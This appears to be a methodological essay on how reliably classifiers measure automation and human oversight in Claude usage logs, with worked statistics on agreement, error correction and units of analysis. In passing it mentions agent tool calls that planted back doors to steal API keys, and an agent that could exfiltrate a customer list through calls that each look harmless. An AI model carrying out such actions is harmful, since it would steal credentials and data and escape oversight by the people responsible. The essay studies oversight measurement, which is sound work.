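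Anthropic describes the shift as broad-based, meaning that it appeared across many occupational categories. Appel and colleagues had made the same argument about the rise in August. This breadth is good evidence against the explanation that people simply brought a different mix of tasks. It can't rule out a change of classifier, because a model that applies the label "directive" more narrowly would do so for both legal questions and Python scripts.

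Directive conversations fell by seven points and total automation by four, so feedback loops must have risen by about three, from roughly 10% to 13%. Anthropic found that task iteration accounted for most of the rise in augmentation. Conversations therefore seem to have shifted from directive use to feedback loops and task iteration, the two modes in which the user returns with further input. Users may have returned more often, but a classifier that gave more weight to later turns would produce the same pattern.

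Later editions do not resolve this. The trade publication PPC Land reported that augmentation on Claude.ai was 53% in February 2026, one point higher than in November. Anthropic attributes the increase to small rises in validation and learning. The mix of conversations also changed, as coursework fell from 19% to 12% and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic (2026) pooled chat with Cowork and sampled continuously for its June edition, so even an overall share from that edition would not be directly comparable with earlier figures.

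In the February edition, Anthropic also reports that users gave Claude more autonomy than in November, a difference significant at *p* < 0.001. That result is little help in judging reliability, because the significance test takes the classifier's ratings as given. It only checks whether chance in sampling could explain the difference, and samples this large almost always rule that out.

At the rate Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio, relabelling 100,000 November conversations with an older model would cost about fifty dollars. That sample would be large enough to measure the gap between two classifiers to within a fraction of a percentage point. The more likely obstacle is that newer models classify conversations better, so nobody wants to keep publishing figures from an old one. Statistical agencies face the same choice when they revise a price index, and they usually publish both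 versions for an overlapping period.

### OpenAI's comparison with human annotators

Relabelling with another Claude model doesn't involve human annotators. Chatterji and colleagues used them to check the classifiers behind OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use. For privacy reasons, they could not have people read ordinary users' messages, so they used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. They compared the classifiers' labels with the human annotators' labels on about 150 messages.

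Agreement between the classifier and the label most annotators chose depended heavily on the question. Kappa was a little above 0.8 for whether a message concerned work, between 0.7 and 0.8 for whether it was asking, doing or expressing, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for its topic. It was below 0.2 for the quality of the interaction, meaning whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer.

The annotators agreed less with one another. Their kappa was roughly two thirds for work, about 0.6 for asking, doing and expressing, under 0.5 for topic, and at most about 0.2 for interaction quality. None of these values clearly reached even Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions.

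Agreeing with a group's majority label is easier than agreeing with any one annotator, because individual mistakes get outvoted. The classifier was compared with the majority label and the annotators with each other, so the results don't show that the classifier reads messages better than people do. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the majority of the others.

The low agreement figures for human readers matter more for measuring oversight. The text often shows whether a message concerns work, but a user's satisfaction usually has to be guessed from what they write next. A better model won't fix disagreement between people who read the same message, because the message doesn't contain the answer. It is at least as hard to tell whether someone is supervising an automated process as whether they are satisfied.

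These results do not apply directly to Anthropic's categories. Chatterji and colleagues did not test "directive" against "feedback loop", and people who chose to share their conversations may write differently from other users. The closest comparison is probably the distinction between asking, doing and expressing, which also requires the coder to judge what kind of exchange is taking place. Human agreement on that distinction was about 0.6, which suggests that the collaboration modes would not be easy to classify either.

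### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

Agreement between coders is evidence about the records only if the coders could have disagreed. Suppose two coders each mislabel 20% of records on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of records and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. The disagreements on the other 32% show that some labels are wrong. If both coders make the same mistakes, they agree on every record and kappa is 1, even though 20% of the labels are wrong.

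Comparing a model with itself is close to that second situation. Two Claude models differ more, but they have the same developer and were probably trained on much of the same text. Both may, for example, label a polite, well-formed request as written by a person when a customer's program assembled it from a template.

Two good classifiers may make the same mistakes even if they use models from different companies, which limits how well one can check the other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to test questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

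Human coders are not fully independent either. Graduate students from one department may share assumptions about what counts as collaboration, and training is meant to make coders' judgements more alike. But researchers can recruit coders with different backgrounds, have them work separately and ask them afterwards why they chose a label. For example, someone who has run an overnight claims system may recognise a templated request that a student would mistake for a person's message.

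When two models disagree, as Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 did, at least one of them must be wrong or the category must be unclear, but agreement does not show that they are right, because they may have the same bias. The four-point gap is a lower limit on the uncertainty that comes from the choice of coder.

### Prompt wording and "LLM hacking"

The instructions given to a model can change a label, as can the choice of model. Handa and colleagues asked for the most frequent pattern in a conversation, but they could just as reasonably have asked for the final one. If a programmer spends six turns learning how a library works and then asks for a finished script, the conversation would be labeled "learning" under the first rule and might be labeled "directive" under the second. Listing the five modes in a different order can also change a model's answers, even though the instructions mean the same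 thing.

When Anthropic developed its newer measures, it compared versions of each classifier that reasoned in writing before answering with versions that answered at once. Written reasoning substantially improved the match with human ratings for three measures, including AI autonomy, so Anthropic kept it for those and dropped it for the others. The autonomy score would presumably be different without it.

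In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured how a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings affects research findings. They call it "large language model hacking" when such a choice leads to a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, producing about 13 million labels. Then they tested 2,361 hypotheses on the models' labels and checked whether the conclusions matched those from human labels.

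About one conclusion in three was wrong with the best models tested, and about half were wrong with small models. Some were Type I errors, in which the model's labels show an effect that the human labels do not, and others were Type II errors, in which the model's labels fail to show a real effect. The risk remained with larger models and even where the labels matched human ones well, because a conclusion about a small difference can flip when only a few labels change.

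Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong when it differed from the human labels, which they assumed were correct. To make this assumption more plausible, they removed items on which the annotators disagreed, which raised the average alpha across tasks to 0.91. But removing disagreements raises alpha almost by definition, and it also removes the hardest cases. They acknowledge that the true risk could be higher or lower than their estimate. Ambiguous records in usage logs can't be thrown away, so I expect classifiers to perform worse there than they did on the cleaned data.

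They advise putting effort into human labels before more elaborate models. On average, 1,000 human annotations carried less risk of a wrong conclusion than any approach based on model labels. If a project has to use a model, they recommend choosing it by its performance on human-labelled examples of the same task.

Anthropic partly follows this advice, since it chose its newer classifiers by how well they matched human ratings rather than by their results. This guards against deliberate hacking, but less well against accidental errors, because the set of transcripts was small and only one researcher rated them, so we don't know whether a second would agree.

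The broad level of the automation share is fairly reliable, since only an extreme prompt would turn 45% into 10%. Conclusions about small changes in the share, or about which of two nearly equal groups is larger, are much less reliable. Readers can judge this best if a report gives the share under several reasonable prompts and models, just as economists show whether a result holds under different specifications.

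Outside researchers could do much of this work for chat without access to Anthropic's logs, by running Handa and colleagues' prompt on WildChat. A useful study would have at least three people separately label several hundred conversations, with extra examples of rare modes such as validation. Models from several developers would then classify the same conversations using a few paraphrases of the prompt. The study would report alpha for the human labels and the full range of automation shares from the models. It would not test the reliability of the enterprise figures, because WildChat contains no business API traffic.

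## Accuracy: errors against human judgement and how to correct for them

A classifier can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Researchers normally judge the accuracy of a usage-log classifier by comparing its labels with those a person would give the same records. In its study of AI agents, Anthropic found that the errors in its human-involvement label run mostly in one direction. Researchers who know how often a classifier errs in each direction can work back from the published share to the true one.

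### A million tool calls

Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. With this definition, the company could study agents without knowing how its customers had built them. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026 on its public API, where thousands of customers run agents. Claude estimated several properties of each call.

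| What Claude estimated | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement | 80% |
| A human is in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The action is irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| A human is involved, among calls for minimal-complexity goals (editing a line of code) | 87% |
| A human is involved, among calls for high-complexity goals (writing a compiler) | 67% |

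Anthropic has two explanations for the drop from 87% to 67%. Approving each step becomes less practical as a task grows longer. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give Claude Code more independence, although the company cannot measure users' experience on the API.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and the vast majority were low-risk. Retrieving medical records for users who asked for them averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. One of the riskiest groups, with a risk score of 6.0, involved planting back doors to steal API keys. Anthropic believes many such calls were tests of the model, not real attacks.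 It also can't tell whether the trades Claude ordered ever took place. A person reading the same records often couldn't tell either, so a label may be wrong about what happened even when it agrees with human judgement.

As with the chat samples, sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point. Mistakes in the labels could change the 73% figure by much more.

### Errors in one direction

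Claude's "no human" labels were nearly always right in the manual checks, but some of its "human" labels were wrong, so Anthropic calls its estimates an upper bound.

This bound only accounts for mistakes in reading the record. A customer's staff may review the agent's work in other software, so the share of calls with any human involvement could still be above 73%. The bound also depends on how the two kinds of error balance. If 5% of the "no human" labels were wrong, human involvement would be undercounted by about 1.4 percentage points, since those labels cover 27% of calls. The published figure would still be too high if more than about 2% of the "human" labels were also wrong.

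Anthropic also applies the upper bound to a different number, 80%, which the main text gives as the share of calls from agents with some safeguard. In a footnote, the company writes that Claude often overestimated human involvement, so it expects 80% to be an upper bound on calls with "direct human oversight". But an agent with restricted permissions has a safeguard even if nobody is watching it. Anthropic may have meant to write 73%. Or it may have reasoned that direct oversight is one kind of safeguard, so it can't be more common than safeguards in general. The bound is then correct but looser than it needs to be, because direct oversight also requires a human in the loop, which limits it to 73%. Neither reading supports the claim that people oversee 80% of agents' actions.

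### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Medical researchers describe the errors of a diagnostic test with four quantities, which also work for a classifier that answers "human" or "no human":

- Sensitivity is the share of calls with a human that the classifier labels "human".
- Specificity is the share of calls without a human that it labels "no human".
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of "human" labels that are right.
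- Negative predictive value is the share of "no human" labels that are right.

Anthropic's result concerns the predictive values. The negative one is close to 1, and the positive one is lower. If every "no human" label is right, the only errors are false "human" labels, so

true share = 73% × precision.

The table works this out for 1,000 calls at two invented levels of precision.

| | Precision 0.9 | Precision 0.8 |
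|---|---|---|
| "Human", correct | 657 | 584 |
| "Human", wrong | 73 | 146 |
| "No human", correct | 270 | 270 |
| "No human", wrong | 0 | 0 |
| True share with a human | 66% | 58% |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Even at a precision of 0.9, the classifier misses 73 of the 343 calls without a human, more than a fifth. Someone looking for unsupervised agents would most want to find those calls. At a precision of 0.8, the share of calls without a human is 42%, about one and a half times the labelled share of 27%.

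Precision also depends on how common human involvement is in the test material. The classifier in the middle column has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.79. If 90% of the calls in a test set involve a human, its precision is 0.98. If only 30% do, its precision is 0.67, although the classifier is no worse at recognising either kind of call. Anthropic therefore can't measure precision on its own employees' use of Claude and apply the result to customers, unless human involvement is about equally common in both. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to stay the same on new material, but they too can change if it contains a larger share of difficult cases.

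### Working back to the true share

Epidemiologists have to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a standard correction in 1978. Let π be the true share, *p* the observed share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The classifier says "human" for a fraction Se of the calls with a human and for a fraction 1 − Sp of the others, so

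*p* = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms with π gives *p* = π × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With *p* = 0.73, Se = 1 and Sp = 0.787 (the middle column's specificity before rounding), the corrected share is 0.517 / 0.787, or 66%, as before. A sensitivity of 0.95 would raise the corrected share to 70%, but 13% of the "no human" labels would then be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly always correct".

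The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, measures how much information the labels contain. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses, in which case no correction is possible. If the error rates are the same in two groups, the observed gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by this denominator. With the values above, the observed 20-point gap between simple and complex tool calls would correspond to a true gap of about 25 points (83% versus 58%).

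The error rates may well differ between simple and complex calls, though. Moderating a forum post is a simple task, and the transcript contains a person's words, which is the situation that misleads Claude. If false "human" labels are concentrated in simple calls, the true gap is smaller than the measured one. The gap would disappear if the labels for complex calls were all correct and 20 of every 87 "human" labels for simple calls were wrong. That would be a high error rate, but ruling it out requires a separate check at each level of complexity.

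Estimates for rare categories are even more sensitive to errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 1 in 200 reversible actions as irreversible and catches 80% of the irreversible ones. The observed 0.8% would then correspond to a true share of about 0.4%, because most of the "irreversible" labels would be false alarms. If it instead raised no false alarms but missed half the irreversible actions, the true share would be 1.6%. The classifier labels more than 99% of actions correctly in both cases, yet the true shares differ by a factor of four.

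Researchers also have to estimate the error rates, which adds uncertainty. If they measured a specificity of 0.79 on 100 calls without a human, and knew the sensitivity was 1, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, about 40 times the sampling error in the uncorrected figure.

### Combining model labels with a random sample of human labels

The Rogan-Gladen formula works only if the error rates apply to the traffic that researchers want to describe. The safest way to make sure of this is to have people check a random sample of that traffic. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample directly:

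corrected share = average model label for all records + average of (human label − model label) for the checked records.

Each label is 1 for "human" and 0 for "no human". Suppose the model labels 73% of all calls "human", and people check a random sample of 1,000 calls. They find 73 false "human" labels and no false "no human" labels. The correct label minus the model's label therefore averages −0.073, and adding this to 0.73 gives a corrected share of 65.7%. The correction works even if the model is inaccurate, because the sample provides an estimate of the model's average error.

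The model labels still help, because people only have to estimate the error and not the whole share. When the model has labelled far more records than people have checked, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √((*e* − *d*²) / *n*),

where *e* is the proportion of checked labels that are wrong, *d* is the average difference between human and model labels, and *n* is the number of checked records. The next table uses this formula to estimate how many calls people would have to read.

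| Precision of "human" labels | Corrected share | For ±3 points | For ±2 points | For ±3 points without model labels | For ±2 points without model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66% | 290 | 650 | 960 | 2,160 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 530 | 1,200 | 1,040 | 2,330 |

One person spending three minutes on each call could read 650 calls in about 33 hours. Adding a second independent reader would double the work but show how often people disagree. An interval of ±2 points would be narrow enough to distinguish 66% from 73%, and more precision is probably unnecessary.

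These numbers assume that the calls are independent. Calls from one customer often share a template, so if Claude mistakes one forum post for an instruction, it will probably make the same mistake with the next. If people read ten calls from each customer and the errors within a customer have a correlation of 0.3, the standard adjustment for clustered samples multiplies the required number of calls by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Reading one call from each of several hundred customers would be much more efficient, as long as researchers account for some customers making far more calls than others.

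Naoki Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for social scientists who use model labels in further analysis. It allows some records a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researchers know each record's chance. For a record that someone has checked, they replace the model label with

model label + (human label − model label) / probability of selection.

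If they checked one in every 1,000 calls labelled "human" and one in every 5,000 labelled "no human", they would read about 730 "human" calls and 54 "no human" calls. A false "human" label would get the adjusted value 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.001, or −999. This value is meaningful only as part of the average, where each checked "human" call represents 1,000 calls. If 73 of the 730 checked "human" labels were wrong, their adjustments would lower the overall "human" share by 7.3 percentage points.

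Unequal selection suits Anthropic's case because most of the uncertainty is about the "human" labels. If the "no human" labels needed no checking, researchers could get an interval of ±3 points at a precision of 0.9 by checking about 205 "human" labels, whereas a simple random sample would need 290 labels. Researchers could also select more of the rare irreversible actions, since a random sample of 650 calls would contain only about five.

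Both methods work for comparisons and regressions as well as simple shares. If people checked 300 calls at each of two levels of complexity and found a precision of about 0.9 at both, the gap between the levels would have a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to test whether a 20-point gap is real. But the corrected intervals are wider than those that treat model labels as correct. In their study of large language model hacking, Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections prevent some false findings but miss more real effects.

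The human labels are also limited by the evidence in the transcript. If readers can't tell from it whether a claims clerk reviews the agent's output, the corrected figure won't show whether that review happens. It only estimates how careful readers would label the records.

### What the published validation supports

Privacy constraints prevent Anthropic's researchers from manually inspecting the underlying data, so they validated the tool-call labels against internal data where possible. Because the calls they checked were not a random sample of customers' traffic, neither prediction-powered inference nor design-based supervised learning can use them to correct the 73% figure.

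The Rogan-Gladen formula could use error rates from internal data, but only if those rates also held for customers. This is doubtful because error rates depend on the kind of call. An agent that checks a server at midnight may be easier to recognise as unattended than one that processes complaints from the public. If Anthropic's own staff use Claude mostly for coding, an internal test would contain few of the harder cases and would probably overestimate specificity for customers. Even exact counts from internal data would not be enough without some evidence that the two kinds of traffic are alike.

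The study's wording also leaves the size of the correction uncertain, though the direction is fairly clear. Anthropic writes that Claude "sometimes" found a human where there was none, and in another footnote that it "often" overestimated human involvement. "Sometimes" could describe a precision of 0.95, which would put the true share at 69%, while "often" could describe 0.7, which would put it at 51%.

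For the measures introduced in January 2026, including the AI autonomy score, Appel and colleagues again used Claude.ai transcripts from users who had given feedback, along with the internal and synthetic data for the API. They acknowledge that none of this data is fully representative, but argue that it resembles real use closely enough to show whether the classifiers work.

Feedback transcripts are a reasonable test for many of these measures, such as whether a conversation is about work, but they would be a poor test for human involvement because somebody who rates an answer has usually read it. A classifier that always answered "human" would do very well on such a sample. The sample also contains hardly any unattended use, which researchers need to measure specificity.

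People who create synthetic data know the right answer for every record and can produce as many unattended calls as they need. But they can only include situations they think of, and they may not think of a misleading template from a customer's system.

Appel and colleagues claim only "directional accuracy" for the final nine classifiers, meaning that a higher score should generally indicate more of the property being measured. For example, they are very confident that tasks whose prompts take more years of education to understand tend to be more complex, but they warn that Claude may underestimate the number of years. They argue that noisy measures can still be informative together and that privacy limits closer checking. They expect the strongest validation to come later, if the measures help explain labour market outcomes.

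Directional accuracy can support comparisons between groups. If sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and error rates are similar across groups, a noisy label ranks the groups correctly, though it usually makes their differences look too small. Anthropic treats its 1-to-10 risk and autonomy scores as comparative indicators, not precise measurements. But the 73% figure is an estimate of an overall share, and directional accuracy can't establish that, because a classifier could rank every group of customers correctly while the true share was 50%. Combining measures helps less than it seems to, because one model produces all of them from the same text, and a mistake about who wrote a message could affect several at once. If error rates also differ between products, even the direction of a comparison between chat and the API becomes uncertain.

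### Checking labels without reading customers' data

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes more detailed validation under similar constraints, for a study of emotional conversations. Three people labelled 11 conversations and resolved their disagreements, then independently labelled 100 more. The conversations came from users who had agreed to share data with the company, for example by submitting feedback. Claude agreed with the human raters 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was mainly for creating content, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back, and 84.3% on the type of conversation.

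Those figures give some idea of how well the classifier works, but they aren't enough to correct for its errors. If Claude pushed back in only a tenth of the conversations, a classifier that labelled every conversation "no" would match human judgement about 90% of the time. Reporting the four counts behind each percentage (correct and incorrect labels of each kind) would let anyone calculate sensitivity and specificity without revealing anything about individual users.

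Automatic records can sometimes replace human readers in checking a classifier's labels. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by type of work, then compared the labels with telemetry on whether each session added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This measures the classifier's precision on the actual sessions without the researchers reading any of them, but it doesn't show how many code-changing sessions the classifier missed. The check was also possible only because a changed line of code leaves a record, which a supervisor's attention may not.

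In the same study, Anthropic notes that coding sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. A reader who skims a four-hour session may miss the moment when the user took over, so when a model and the reader disagree, the model might be right. In those cases, researchers could ask the person who ran the session, since that person at least knows whether they were present.

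Public data is easier to check but can be misleading. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups ask their own questions about Claude usage data through Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups received only aggregated results. Before the full analysis, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic adds that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying conversations. Its own teams usually revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not because each new dataset needed a privacy review.

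Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. The appendix also warns that Claude will judge every conversation if a question requires it to, even when the text contains almost no relevant evidence. A question about human involvement therefore needs an option such as "cannot tell". Anthropic's agent study included options like "not inferable", though a model still has to recognise when to use them.

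Clio's earlier validation tested only descriptions of a conversation's topic, and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. In the appendix, Anthropic advises against citing these accuracy figures to support judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. The same caution should apply to judgements about whether a person is supervising an agent, because the text may not state that either.

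Outsiders cannot yet examine the traffic that matters most for the 73% figure. The pilot excluded data from API customers and from Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain that AI companies release only the usage data they want people to see. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-leads an independent project to collect and analyse AI conversations, told Guo that there is no independent source to corroborate the companies' reports.

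METR, one of the outside groups and a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, then compared the estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the two correlated. Anthropic could run a similar test for human involvement by recording which of its own agents run unattended, then measuring the classifier's errors separately for chat applications, scheduled jobs, moderation and coding. It could publish the corrected share under several assumptions about how common each type is among customers.

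Anthropic could get the missing sample from its API customers. It could randomly select several hundred and ask them to run the published classification prompt on a few of their own tool calls, chosen at random. Customers can check the labels because they know whether an employee was involved, even if that employee reviewed the results in other software. They would return only the counts of correct and incorrect labels, so no transcript would leave their systems. Some would refuse, and companies with little supervision might be the least willing to answer. Anthropic could check for part of this bias by comparing the model's labels for customers who took part with those for customers who refused, since it already has both.

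## Unit of analysis: what one record can and cannot show

Anthropic's 73% figure for human involvement is a share of tool calls. Even if every label is right, counting by session, customer or person could give a quite different share. The unit determines which text a coder reads for each label and how much each case counts in the total.

### Sampling, coding and context units

Stemler (2001), in *An Overview of Content Analysis*, describes three kinds of unit. The sampling unit is what researchers draw from the population, the coding unit (which he calls the recording unit) is what they label, and the context unit limits how much surrounding text the coder considers. In a study of school mission statements, the sampling unit was a whole statement, the context unit was a sentence and the coding unit was an idea about the purpose of school. A sentence that promised social skills, responsible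 citizens and emotional growth therefore received three codes. Stemler admits that using sentences as the context unit was arbitrary and that paragraphs would have worked as well.

Anthropic has used several combinations of units. One of the newest links survey answers from about 9,700 people to a random sample of up to 20 sessions per person. Anthropic launched the survey in April 2026.

| Analysis | Sampling unit | Coding unit | Context unit |
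|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, Claude.ai | Conversation | Conversation | The whole conversation |
| Economic Index, API | Prompt-response pair | Prompt-response pair | The pair alone |
| Study of agents, API | Tool call | Tool call | The system prompt and the conversation up to that call |
| Study of expertise, Claude Code | Session | Session | The whole session |
| Economic Index Survey | Person | Session | The whole session |

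The two API analyses label records of similar size but give the classifier different amounts of context. A model keeps no memory between requests, so a customer's program usually resends the earlier messages each time. The study of agents includes this history in the context, while the Economic Index includes only a single request and its response. Neither includes what happened next, so if a user reverses an agent's edit a minute later, the record of the edit looks the same as if the user had accepted it.

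Someone also has to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. Krippendorff (2014) points out in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* that most content analyses use long, coherent texts such as speeches, interviews and streams of email. Coders may divide these texts differently before they label anything. In usage logs, software makes the divisions, so every coder gets the same units, but these may not match the work. One person might plan a holiday and repair a spreadsheet in a single chat, while another spreads one report over five chats. Anthropic measures whether a conversation contains more than one task, which addresses the first case. The second is harder to detect because the evidence is in separate records.

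### One coding session, counted five ways

Suppose a programmer turns on auto-approve and asks a coding agent to fix invoices that show the wrong due date. The agent makes 12 tool calls to read files and run tests, then asks whether due dates should skip public holidays. She says yes. She interrupts after another 18 calls because the agent has started to edit the payments code, and tells it to leave that code alone. It makes 10 more calls and reports that the tests pass.

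If each response contains at most one tool call, the session has 42 prompt-response pairs: 40 that end in a tool call, one that ends in the question and one that ends in the final report. The session also has three turns, because Anthropic counts a turn in Claude Code from when Claude starts working until it stops.

| Unit | Records | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Part of one | One of up to 20 sessions, so it counts for at least 5% of her automation share |
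| Session | 1 | One collaboration mode, plus the fact that she interrupted and answered a question |
| Turn | 3 | One ends in a question, one in an interruption and one in finished work |
| Prompt-response pair | 42 | The newest input comes from the programmer in three pairs and from a tool in 39 |
| Tool call | 40 | Three follow directly from something she wrote, and all 40 have her opening request in their history |

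A classifier would probably label this session directive, because she handed over a task and wrote little afterwards. One that gave more weight to her correction might label it task iteration. Because the session gets only one label, its automation share is either 100% or 0%, and her two interventions affect that share only if they change the label.

The isolated pairs could make the work look more automated. In 39 of them, the newest input is a file or a test result, with no sign of a person. "Leave the payments code alone" is a correction in the session, but on its own it could be mistaken for a new instruction and labeled "directive". Her answer about public holidays may be too short to classify. Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits coding into smaller API calls, which count as distinct tasks, so one repair might also appear under debugging, testing and several other headings.

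For tool calls, the result depends on how involvement is defined. A classifier with the full history could reasonably find human involvement in all 40 calls, since she made the request that started the work. If involvement requires new input just before the call, the count falls to three, or 7.5%. The first 12 calls follow only her request, the next 18 also follow her answer, and the last 10 also follow her correction. A random call from early in the session therefore provides less evidence about her involvement than one from the end.

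Her interruption rate depends heavily on the denominator. She interrupted 100% of her sessions, 33% of her turns and, if we count one interruption against 40 actions, 2.5% of the agent's tool calls.

The 40 calls share a history, so they are also not 40 independent pieces of evidence. Stemler notes that Cohen's kappa assumes independent units, and that coding the same district's mission statement for two of its schools would violate that assumption. Similarly, two coders' agreement on all 40 calls may reflect a single shared judgment about who wrote the opening request.

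Anthropic could use all five units if she worked in Claude Code, but only the pairs and tool calls if a customer had built the same agent on the API.

### How the same use can be 27% or 77% automated

Imagine 100 sessions. Ninety are chats with one record each, and 20% of these chats are automated. The other ten are agent sessions with 40 records each, and 90% of these sessions are automated. For simplicity, all records from one session get the same label.

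| | Sessions | Automated sessions | Records | Automated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 90 | 18 | 90 | 18 |
| Agent sessions | 10 | 9 | 400 | 360 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 490 | 378 |

The automation share is 27% by session but 77% (378/490) by record. Both calculations use the same people and labels. The shares differ because agent sessions make up 10% of sessions but 82% of records.

If session *i* has *n*ᵢ records, and *a*ᵢ is 1 when it is automated and 0 when it is not, then for *N* sessions

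share by session = Σ*a*ᵢ / *N*

share by record = Σ*n*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ.

The share by record can change even when people's behaviour stays the same. If a software update makes the agents work in smaller steps, and each session then produces 80 records, the share by record rises to 83% while the share by session stays at 27%. A researcher who had only the records might conclude that people were delegating more.

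Researchers who know the length of each session can undo this weighting by counting each record as 1/*n*ᵢ of a session. The 360 automated agent records then count as nine sessions. But isolated API records do not provide session lengths.

Anthropic acknowledges that the sample in its study of agents overrepresents deployments that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly, and reflects the volume of agent activity more than the range of uses. This weighting probably lowers the 73% figure. Human involvement was less common in calls for complex goals, so if those goals also take more calls, a share calculated by session would be higher.

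Researchers could partly solve the problem without linking records by sampling only requests with no earlier messages. Each session has exactly one opening request, so every session would get equal weight. In the invented example, this sample would contain 100 records, 27 of them automated. The method wouldn't work well for programs that delete old messages or start helper agents with an empty history, because those create extra requests that look like openings. The sample also wouldn't show later corrections, but it would give a rough idea of how much of an API figure comes from long sessions.

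### Which unit suits which question

Counting by record makes sense for measuring risk, because each action is another chance to delete a file or email the wrong customer. If agents take a million actions a day, it matters how many of those actions have a person nearby, even if a few long sessions account for most of them. But a single tool call is too small a unit to reveal some risks. An agent might read a customer list, save it to a file and upload the file to an outside server, and each call could look ordinary on its own.

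Researchers need sessions to learn whether people steer and correct a model, because a correction only makes sense alongside the work it corrects. Turns are useful for measuring when people step in and how long the model works before they do.

A study of how many people delegate their work must use the person as its unit, so that someone with thirty sessions counts once. The estimate for each person is then imprecise. If half of someone's sessions are automated, a sample of 20 sessions estimates that share with a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With five sessions, the minimum that Anthropic accepted for its survey, the margin is about 44 points. The average across thousands of people can still be precise, but the noise in individual estimates tends to weaken any measured relationship between how people use Claude and what they say about it.

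Finished work can be a better unit for comparing products. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic reports that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Counting human messages would give the typical chat or Cowork post 13 times the weight of the typical Claude Code post, while counting API calls might favour Claude Code. Counting posts weights them equally and makes the difference in human involvement easier to see. However, a person who wrote only one prompt may still have edited the post carefully afterwards.

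Whether a business has adequate oversight depends on the deployment, meaning the agent, its permissions, the software around it and the people responsible for it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, which also makes it a property of the deployment rather than of any one request. A customer account is a poor substitute for a deployment in this analysis, because one company may run a closely supervised legal assistant and an unattended email sorter through the same account.

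### What no unit recovers

Suppose an online shop's agent can call a tool named "issue refund". The shop's software holds any refund above £200 until an employee approves it, but immediately returns "request accepted" to the agent. The API record then shows a refund with no human involvement. The rest of the session doesn't show the approval either, because the employee works in a different program. A record can also suggest oversight that didn't happen. For example, the system prompt might still include a line saying that staff review every refund, months after they stopped doing so.

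A log also doesn't show what people do with the output after the model returns it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for building Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude interviews people about how they use AI. Interviews can supply some of the missing information, though people may misremember how carefully they checked an answer, or describe what they think they should have done rather than what they did.

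A recent study of Claude conversations shows how easily a conclusion can go beyond the log. As part of Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations. According to Anthropic, the lab also found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. A transcript can support the second finding when a user returns with an edited version or says what they plan to change, but it can't show what happens to text that someone copies into another program.

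The third gap is that a record may not show whether an action was real. A developer might test the refund agent on 500 old complaints with a copy of the shop's database. The tool has the same name and the calls look the same, but no money moves. Anthropic says its labels for risk, autonomy and human involvement do not distinguish such tests from real use.

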